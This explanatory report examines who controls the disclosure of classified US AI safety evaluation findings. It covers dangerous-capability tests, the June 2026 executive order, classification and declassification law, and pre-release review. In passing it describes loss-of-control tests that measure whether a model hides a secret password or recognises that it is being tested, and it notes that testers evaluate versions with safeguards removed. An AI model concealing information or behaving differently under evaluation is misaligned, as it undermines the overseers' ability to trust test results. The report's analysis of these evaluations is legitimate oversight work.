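# Publishing classified AI safety evaluation findings: who controls disclosure, and what happens when the executive objects

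## How frontier models are tested in secret, and what the tests produce

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The companies that develop AI models run most of these tests on their own models. Governments now run them too, concentrating on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some government testing takes place on classified computer systems, which hold information that an authorised official has marked secret because its release could damage national security. Most of the results never reach the public.

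A classified test may establish that a model can break into well-defended computers or help a chemist make a poison. Legislators, rival companies and ordinary users may all have reason to want that finding. Whether they get it depends on who has the power to release it, and on what other routes to disclosure remain when the President or an agency under the President refuses. The question is most pressing in the United States, where President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, creating a standing system of classified tests for AI models' hacking ability.

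### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

Most of the secrecy surrounds dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause mass harm on its own or help a person do so. The tests mainly cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot reliably stop it.

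The simplest such test is a written exam. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with the US Commerce Department's model-testing unit. It has 600 chemistry questions, written by experts and reviewed by doctoral-level evaluators. Each is "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models that identified a question as dual-use usually still answered it.

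An exam of this sort measures knowledge, but making a weapon takes much more than that. Testers therefore also run uplift trials, in which people attempt a long task with the model's help and graders compare their work with that of people who lack the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes a trial on novel chemical agents. Seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, though the model made arithmetic errors, could not reliably write correct molecular notation, and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. Ten people is a small sample, so a result like this depends heavily on the graders' judgement.

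To assess hacking ability, testers have a model find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. Mythos 5 scored far higher on such tasks than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in the spring. Loss of control is harder to test because the concern is what a model would do in a situation that nobody has staged. Anthropic's testers used indirect measures, such as whether the model could hide a secret password and how often it recognised that it was being tested. They rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for any model before Mythos Preview.

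### Why some tests run on classified systems

The test material is often secret too. Grading an answer about nuclear weapon design requires knowing the right answer, which governments guard closely, so a private company cannot write the test alone. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic had let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for U.S. nuclear weapons, "red-team" its Claude 3 Sonnet model since April 2024. In these tests, experts tried to make the model reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in a top secret environment before.

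That work shows how a classified test can produce something outsiders can use. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year of red-teaming the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, and wrote it at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an automatic filter for conversations. Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, they tested the filter on several hundred artificial prompts instead of real data. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's published account includes those figures but no results from the red-teaming itself. The partnership's future is in doubt because in early 2026 the Energy Department told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security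 & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that, at Trump's direction, it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

In hacking tests, the target may be secret as well. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that US intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computers (carried by The Standard as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*). A full account of that exercise would effectively be a list of places to attack.

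Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing them measures their refusals as well as their underlying abilities. Testers want to measure the abilities alone, because an attacker who tricks a model past its refusals or steals its files could use those abilities. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. That version must be closely guarded, which a classified facility can do. The need to guard the model is not by itself a reason to classify its score, though the two are easily confused.

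### The testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it. In late 2026 it acquired another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), receives.

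CAISI cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so it works through agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST (2026) summarised the terms in slides from March. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that testers may attack the model in ways that would get an ordinary customer banned. The two sides share evaluation results confidentially to improve the model's safeguards and the tests. The Congressional Research Service observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

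On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that remained unreleased. This is the most often cited figure about the work, but it does not show how many evaluations CAISI published or how many ran on classified systems. NIST wrote that the agreements "support" testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models would be tested there. CAISI's publications in this period included critical assessments of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That matches the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, at least as excerpted in NIST's slides. The excerpt uses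 the verb "publish" for evaluations of Chinese models and guidelines for evaluators, while its instruction on national-security evaluations is to build, maintain and update them.

CAISI chairs a wider group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies. TRAINS gives the testers expertise that the Commerce Department lacks, and one of its stated goals is to distribute findings to partners in the national security community. It covers subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. NIST does not list loss of control among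 them, which leaves that area mostly to developers and to independent evaluators, organisations outside both government and the developer.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was a member of TRAINS from the start. The June 2026 order made it the most important tester.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

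The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process", a standing secret test of AI models' advanced hacking abilities. The three are the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Defense Secretary, acting through the Director of the NSA; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the Director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which has done more than 40 evaluations, so CAISI has no assigned part in the benchmark.

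A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability reaches a threshold set by the NSA Director, who first consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not define the term, nor does it name the official who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the text as giving the Director both jobs, and objects that one office then writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already hold the necessary clearances, as independent assessors.

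Under the voluntary testing framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That may be well before public release, though news reports usually describe the 30 days as ending at public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the designation as covered, which rests on a classified test that the company can neither see nor contest.

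The government receives a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms plainly protect the developer's material, but the order leaves to the framework whether they also cover what the government learns from that material.

Officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and nothing else in section 3 covers who sees them. The order does not require officials to publish the results, or a summary of them, or to report to Congress. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order to see its own score.

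*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the administration had finished the framework on time. The administration has not released the text, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that it had declined to hand over key documents after a lawsuit. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose which companies took part. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

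Section 3 covers only hacking. Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen or a nuclear device, and tests for loss of control, remain under CAISI's agreements, the TRAINS agencies' own programmes and whatever testing the developers do themselves.

### The six parts of a finding

A finding is anything that an evaluation establishes. People who argue over whether to publish one often have different parts of it in mind, so it helps to separate six: the test items, the threshold, the method, the score, the conclusion and the decision. One strand of Anthropic's biological testing of Mythos 5 is a useful example because the company reported all six parts, in varying detail. "CB-2" is Anthropic's name for the level at which a model could help create novel chemical or biological weapons.

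| Part | What it is | Anthropic's biological testing of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The questions, tasks or target systems | Design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered rice pathogen |
| Threshold | The level that triggers a consequence | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a novel weapon would require |
| Method | Who ran the test, on which version of the model, with what tools and grading | Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each paired with an expert in using AI models; 16 hours; independent graders |
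| Score | The measured result | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Conclusion | What the testers infer about risk | Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but far less clearly than earlier models did |
| Decision | What someone did about it | General release only with new filters on advanced biology; the unfiltered model for vetted users |

Drawing a conclusion from a score takes judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model in this example had not crossed the threshold, because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. A reader who saw only the score might think it had, since the model appeared to eliminate the specialists' advantage. The company published enough of its method for others to explain why they disagree.

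Each part also carries its own risk if disclosed. Test items are the most sensitive, and there are reasons to withhold them even when they contain nothing secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions and score well without the general skill. Scale announced DualChem's scores but kept the test data out of the models' reach. Thresholds are much safer to publish. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, points to export controls as a precedent in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). For decades the rules have set public limits, such as the key length of an encryption product, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. This shows that a public threshold and a secret method can coexist, though the analogy is imperfect because hacking ability, unlike key length, can't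 simply be read off a product.

A leaked test result is hard to interpret without the method behind it. After the exercise on government computers, Senator Mark Warner said at a congressional hearing that NSA head Joshua Rudd had told him the model got into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stressed that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. These accounts describe very different levels of danger, and the public cannot judge between them without knowing what access the model started with and what counted as breaking in.

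Decisions can become public while the basis for them stays secret. De Mooy lists two from the weeks after the order: a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models through an export-control order, and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both were public, but the government had published no criteria for either.

### Three reasons a finding stays unpublished

Classification is the most formal reason for secrecy. Once an authorised official marks information secret, the marking binds everyone with access to it, even those who disagree with it. The benchmark under the June 2026 order is classified by design, and so are the weapons data behind the NNSA's tests.

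Other findings are unclassified but withheld, meaning they carry no marking but officials decline to release them. CAISI's reports on model capabilities now appear to fall into this category. CAISI used to publish them, but the administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

A contract can also forbid release. The agreements under which CAISI shares results confidentially with developers do this, and the framework's nondisclosure terms may as well. Such contracts usually protect commercial interests. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes research with a non-profit software group on how to evaluate rigorously when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential for reasons such as intellectual property.

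One evaluation can fall under all three. Suppose the NSA runs its classified benchmark on an unreleased model that a developer has supplied under a nondisclosure term, and an official then writes a one-line unclassified summary but does not release it. The test items are classified, the contract covers the details of the model, and only an official's choice keeps the summary from the public. A different party controls each restriction, so the benchmark would stay classified even if the developer waived its nondisclosure term.

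## Who can classify a finding and who can declassify it

Presidents have written most of the rules on which government information is secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), they have set the standards by executive order since Franklin Roosevelt's in 1940, and for half a century they issued a new order almost every time the White House changed party. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) broke that pattern by outlasting Trump's first administration and Biden's, and it is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, issued new appeal procedures under it on 17 August 2026 (ISOO 2026). No President appears to have amended the order's text.

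### What an official must establish

An official may classify new information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the legal power to classify. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. The official must also determine that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

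The power to make that initial decision, known as original classification authority, belongs to the President, the Vice President and officials who hold it in writing. The Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010) lists the officials Obama designated. The Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, whose departments now run the classified AI benchmark, may classify information up to Top Secret. The Energy Secretary, whose department tests models for nuclear risk, may too. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI, may go no higher than Secret. The department's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information* regulation confirms that nobody at Commerce may originally classify anything as Top Secret. The NSA Director is not on the list, so NSA officials need a written delegation from within the Defense Department.

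For AI, the most important condition is the link to the government, because private companies build the models and run most of the tests. It is usually clear who owns or produced a test result. Whether the government controls it is harder to determine, and Obama's order does not define "control." President Clinton's 1995 order defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. If that definition still applies, an agency does not control a company's test results merely because it holds a copy.

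The subjects that can be classified include intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Almost any result from a hacking or weapons test fits one of these. A result about loss of control fits less neatly, though an official could probably classify it under "scientific, technological, or economic matters".

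Whether a finding can be classified therefore depends mostly on the damage test, which concerns the harm from disclosure. The score of an extremely dangerous model may not be classifiable, because an adversary may gain nothing from learning it. The classification level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who is in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower.

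The official who classifies information should also name a date or event after which it is no longer sensitive, such as the release of a patch for a software flaw. If the official cannot name one, the default term is ten years, which can be extended to 25. Only information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can start with a longer term. A separate rule declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years, but agencies may seek exemptions, including for current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. Even the ten-year default is long for a finding about a model that its developer may replace within months.

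### How one decision spreads through a classification guide

Most classified documents never go through this analysis individually. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its marking into the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it doesn't require the power to classify. Agencies make the process systematic with classification guides, which list the classified elements of a subject with a level and duration for each. A senior official approves each guide personally and in writing.

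If a classification guide for an AI benchmark contained the entry "results showing that a model can exploit industrial control systems: Secret, 25 years", every tester who later obtained such a result would have to mark it Secret. So would anyone who mentioned the result in a briefing or included it in a comparison of ten models. None of them would have to consider whether releasing that particular result would do harm. A poorly drafted entry can therefore keep hundreds of harmless findings secret, including findings about models that did not exist when the official approved it.

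The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in 2010 that agencies were using more than two thousand classification guides. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* covers a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the deputy defense secretary blamed the department's outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. An Air Force notice two months earlier had mentioned hundreds of officials with original classification authority, high error rates and frequent overclassification. The department is to test an AI-aided tool that could become its "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. A single reference would make a wrong entry easier to find and correct, but it would also apply the error more consistently until someone corrected it.

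Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals a further connection that meets the tests for classification. For example, a table of ten public scores could be classified if it showed which kind of power-grid equipment the government had found easiest to attack.

### Limits on the power to classify, and how insiders can use them

Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. An official who knowingly breaks these rules can face the same administrative penalties as one who leaks, up to removal from the job, though a leaker can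 also face criminal prosecution.

These bans are hard to enforce because they depend on the official's purpose. Suppose an agency classified a report supporting Senator Warner's claim that Mythos got into almost all of the NSA's classified systems. The agency could cite a real danger of revealing weaknesses, but the report would also be deeply embarrassing, and an outsider could not tell which consideration had moved the official. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), argues that overclassification is rampant and that administrations of both parties have exploited it. She is criticizing the system as a whole, and there is little public evidence so far about AI findings.

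An agency may classify a finding it has never officially released, even after someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency head, the deputy or the designated senior official must take part personally or direct the work, and the agency must decide document by document. A CAISI report that is unclassified but withheld could therefore become classified in response to a journalist's request. Reclassifying information that the agency has declassified and released is much harder. The agency head must approve it in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is rarely possible once a document is on the internet.

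An authorised holder of classified information has a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Authorised holders, who could include an engineer at an AI developer as well as an NSA employee, are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification that seems improper. The agency must offer review by an impartial official or panel and must not retaliate. The holder can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the National Security Advisor's staff, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office, and the Justice, Defense and State Departments. Outsiders can reach the same panel through requests for declassification review.

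A successful appeal can have wide effects, because ISOO requires agencies to rewrite their classification guides to match the panel's decisions. Appeals also take a long time. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director counted more than 1,200 awaiting a decision. Only the President can overturn the panel. A successful appeal removes only the classification marking, and the agency can still decline to publish the finding.

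### Who can lift a classification

The official who classified a finding can declassify it while still in the same post. So can that official's successor or supervisor, if they hold original classification authority, and anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. The power to declassify an NSA finding therefore rests with the NSA and the Defense Department. The Treasury and Homeland Security Secretaries help run the benchmark but have no general power to release the NSA's findings.

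Two officials outside the originating agency have limited power over declassification. ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities after consulting the head of the intelligence agency that produced it. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, so this power could cover some AI findings.

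Much may depend on who holds that post. Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026) reported on 1 July that Trump had given Bill Pulte, his acting director, wide permission to declassify. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official who warned that someone indifferent to the damage could release a great deal, including cyber exploits. Pulte's tenure was over by 28 July, when Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, welcomed its end in a statement.

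In exceptional cases, the agency head or senior agency official may also release information that still meets the tests for secrecy, if they decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage. This is the order's most promising provision for a finding about a serious public danger, but it leaves the choice entirely to the official and gives nobody a right to court review. A leak does not declassify anything, so if a newspaper printed an NSA score, NSA employees would still have to treat it as secret.

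### The President's power and the reading of *Egan*

The order binds officials because the President issued it, and the President can rewrite it. It is less clear how far Congress can bind the President. Both sides of that argument rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988.

The Navy had refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a civilian worker, and dismissed him. The Court had to decide only whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive body that hears federal employees' appeals, could review the reasons for the refusal. It held that Congress had not given the Board that power. The Court also wrote in its opinion that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

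Presidents have treated that passage as a grant of control. Soon after the ruling, the Justice Department quoted it in a brief to argue that the President may decide what is classified and who may see it. George W. Bush invoked the same idea in 2004 when he signed an intelligence law that regulated access to secrets. Trump did so in 2017, when he objected to a requirement to notify Congress 30 days before creating a new special access programme, a category of secrets with extra restrictions. He said he expected to give notice in most cases as a courtesy. In the same month, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017) judged it more likely than not that a President may disclose classified information to foreign agents in the national interest.

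Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress studied how more than 180 judicial decisions had used *Egan* and concluded that nothing in *Egan* gives the President exclusive power over classified information (Aftergood, 2009, *A Critical Look at Navy v. Egan*). The Court wrote that judges have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", a qualification that Fisher stressed and that the executive's lawyers tend to omit.

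Fisher's reading fits the opinion better, since a statute may still be able to limit a power that exists without one. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Court also wrote that Congress could order the executive to adopt new classification procedures or could create its own, subject only to executive privilege, the President's qualified right to keep some information from the other branches. But these remarks were not necessary to decide either case, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on how far Congress may regulate classification.

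On Fisher's reading, Congress could rewrite much of the order. It could, for instance, raise the damage standard or forbid officials to classify a bare evaluation score. A law requiring disclosure of a particular military secret over the President's objection would face much stronger constitutional resistance. Congress has mostly avoided testing the limits of its power, and the President still defines what counts as secret, apart from nuclear information. In 1994 Congress required background checks and basic fairness in decisions about clearances, and the legislators who negotiated the text said they did not mean to affect the President's authority over clearances. In 2000 it created the Public Interest Declassification Board, but the same act disclaimed any limit on agency heads' power to classify. According to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it can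 assess whether a classification is proper when members of Congress ask, and then makes recommendations to the President.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Congress did legislate on nuclear weapons, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes only data that the government has removed from it. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret". No official needs to examine it first or describe the damage that its release would do.

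Obama's order leaves the rules for Restricted Data intact, so its ordinary time limits on classification do not apply to that data. The Energy Department decides what to release based on whether publication would pose an undue risk to the common defence and security. For data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments must agree, and the President decides if they do not.

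The definition of Restricted Data does not require that the government own or produce the data, or that a human write it. If a commercial model gave a private tester correct and still-secret details of a warhead design, the output would appear to be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. A statement that the model correctly answered 30% of a set of nuclear questions would be much less likely to qualify, although a list of the questions it got right might.

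Courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally use the Act to stop private people from publishing work based on public sources. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. No equivalent regime covers biological, chemical or hacking findings, so the government must satisfy the order's four conditions to classify them.

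### One exploit, four testers

Suppose a frontier model writes a working exploit for a named industrial controller, such as a small computer that opens valves in a water plant. The finding includes the exploit code, the flaw it uses, the name of the device and the fact that the model succeeded. The law treats this finding very differently depending on who made the finding.

If the NSA made the finding, the government produced it, and an NSA official with delegated authority can classify it. The most obvious ground is the vulnerability of infrastructure, and intelligence methods would be another if the agency might use the flaw itself. In practice the tester would probably apply a classification guide. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that a benchmark is kept secret to stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government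 can and cannot detect. That reason applies better to the code and the test than to the bare statement that a model can attack controllers of some unnamed type. To classify that statement, an official would have to describe the damage that disclosing it would do, and the order leaves that judgement to the official.

Hickok points out that the developer's employees without clearances might not learn how their own model scored on the NSA's test. Cleared employees could learn the result but not tell uncleared colleagues. Classifying the result does not classify the model, however, so uncleared employees who had never seen the result could run their own test.

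CAISI is also part of the government, so its finding meets the ownership condition. The Commerce Secretary or an official with delegated authority could classify it as Secret on the same infrastructure ground. If the testers thought it deserved Top Secret, they would have to protect it and send it to an agency that has an interest in the subject and can classify at that level. That agency would have 30 days to decide. If the testers had used an NSA test item or guide, they would have to copy the NSA's marking. If nobody marked the finding, it would remain unclassified, but the Commerce Department could still decline to release it.

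If the government classifies a CAISI finding late, the developer might already hold an unclassified copy, because CAISI shares results with developers in confidence. The nondisclosure terms of its agreement would still bind the company, but Obama's order provides no clear way to impose a new marking on a private recipient who has no clearance and never agreed to protect classified information.

A developer that finds an exploit with its own staff, money and computers is in the strongest position to publish. The government did not own or produce the information and, in the ordinary sense of the word, does not control it, so no official can classify it, however dangerous it is. If the company reports the exploit to an agency, officials may classify their own analysis of it, but the company's original knowledge remains its own.

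This protection weakens as companies work more closely with the government. ExecutiveGov reported that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A test that a company ran to fulfil such a contract could count as "produced for" the government. The June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and AI companies voluntarily work together to find and validate software flaws. If company engineers and government analysts found the controller's flaw together through the clearinghouse, it would be unclear who had produced the finding, because the order does not define joint work.

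An independent evaluator that works without government money or material is as free from classification as the developer. But contractors and grantees who believe a finding needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which again has 30 days to decide. Contract work is plainly "for" the government, but a grant usually supports the researcher's own project, so it is doubtful whether grant-funded findings meet the ownership condition, even though the order includes grantees in that procedure. If the evaluator used a classified test item, any report that revealed the item would inherit its marking.

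How a finding reaches the US government matters more than the evaluator's nationality. If Britain's AISI found the exploit and passed it to CAISI in confidence, it would become "foreign government information". The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security, so a US official could classify it with little further justification.

### Two tools that reach private findings

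Where the government cannot classify a private finding, two other bodies of law may still restrict it.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can renew it. The applicant can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and seek compensation, but violating the order by publishing can forfeit the patent and lead to prosecution. The statute covers wholly private inventions as well as those in which the government has an ownership interest, although the Congressional Research Service mentions only the latter.

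This law would rarely apply to a safety finding, because the fact that a model can attack a controller is not an invention. A new system for generating such exploits automatically might be one, and a developer that sought a patent on it would expose it to a secrecy order. Developers could avoid the law by not applying for a patent, and most AI companies can protect such a system by keeping it secret.

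Export controls have a wider reach. The Commerce Department restricts sending listed software and technical information to foreign countries, and it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The lists include certain tools and technology for intrusion software. The rules make exceptions for reporting a vulnerability to those who can fix it and for responding to a cyber incident, so a company could normally send details of the controller's flaw to a foreign manufacturer. Sending the working exploit to a foreign research partner for other purposes might require a licence.

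The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not cover unclassified information that someone has published for anyone to read. A developer may therefore be free to publish a finding even when it would need permission to share the same technical details privately with one foreign laboratory. Encryption source code is a partial exception. The State Department's separate rules on military technology are less clear about whether a person needs approval before publishing technical data. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits either set of rules.

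Export controls restrict sharing exploit code and methods much more than publishing scores and conclusions. They can also apply to the model itself, as in the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company in that position may be legally free to publish a finding that embarrasses the government but still need that government's permission to sell its product.

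## How a report is reviewed, cut or stopped before release

A government report on a frontier model can stay unpublished even if no official classifies any of it. The testers who write it need the consent of security reviewers, other agencies whose information they used, and their own managers. Since June 2026, White House officials have reportedly also had a say. The June 2026 order sets no deadline for any of these people to decide and gives the testers no way to appeal.

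### From draft to release

Security review begins while the testers are still writing. Under Obama's order, whoever writes a document that contains secrets must mark each portion, usually each paragraph, as unclassified (U), Confidential (C), Secret (S) or Top Secret (TS). The document takes the level of its most sensitive portion, so a single Secret paragraph makes a fifty-page report Secret. The marks show a later reviewer which other portions can be released. If secrets make up only a small part of the text, authors must, where practicable, move them into a classified addendum so that the main report can be public.

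Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased American model for hacking ability with help from the NSA. The combination is realistic, because the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. The draft might contain these passages:

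| Passage | Likely marking | Whose consent CAISI needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score on a public benchmark | (U) | Its own leadership |
| How the model got past a defence used on government networks | (S) | The NSA |
| A weakness that Britain's AISI reported in confidence | (C) or higher | The British government |
| The model's size and training details | (U), marked proprietary | The developer |
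| The overall conclusion about risk | (U), or (S) if it reveals the NSA's passage | Everyone whose information it reveals |

CAISI cannot declassify another agency's passage, so it must refer the draft to each agency whose information appears there, and each agency returns its own cuts. An agency formally controls only its own passages, but in practice it can delay the whole report because CAISI has to wait for the slowest reply. The developer's consent also matters because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority.

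If the cuts make a report impossible to follow, its authors can write an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies routinely do this with a "tear line", a line in a report below which the text has a lower classification and can go to a wider audience. The authors choose which details the summary leaves out. "The model can attack industrial control systems under some conditions" and "the model took control of seven of nine test plants" might both be fit for release, but they would give a legislator very different impressions.

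Security reviewers decide whether a passage is secret. Managers then decide whether to publish the rest, and they need no legal ground to refuse. For a CAISI report, those managers include the center's director, the head of NIST and the Commerce Department's political appointees. The White House can step in at any point because all of them answer to the President. The national security memorandum that accompanied the June 2026 order explicitly calls for the National Security Advisor to review several of the resulting documents before publication, as Horizon notes.

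A review can end in permission to publish in full, a redacted text, an instruction to wait, or a refusal. Readers can see that a blacked-out paragraph is missing, but a delay is much harder to see from outside. For AI models, delay can amount to refusal because the findings go out of date so quickly. CAISI can publish quickly when its superiors allow it. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in early May, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

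### The procedure for software flaws

The government already has a formal procedure for a similar choice. When an agency discovers a flaw in commercial software, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process settles which. ("Equities" is Washington's word for the interests that agencies have in a decision.)

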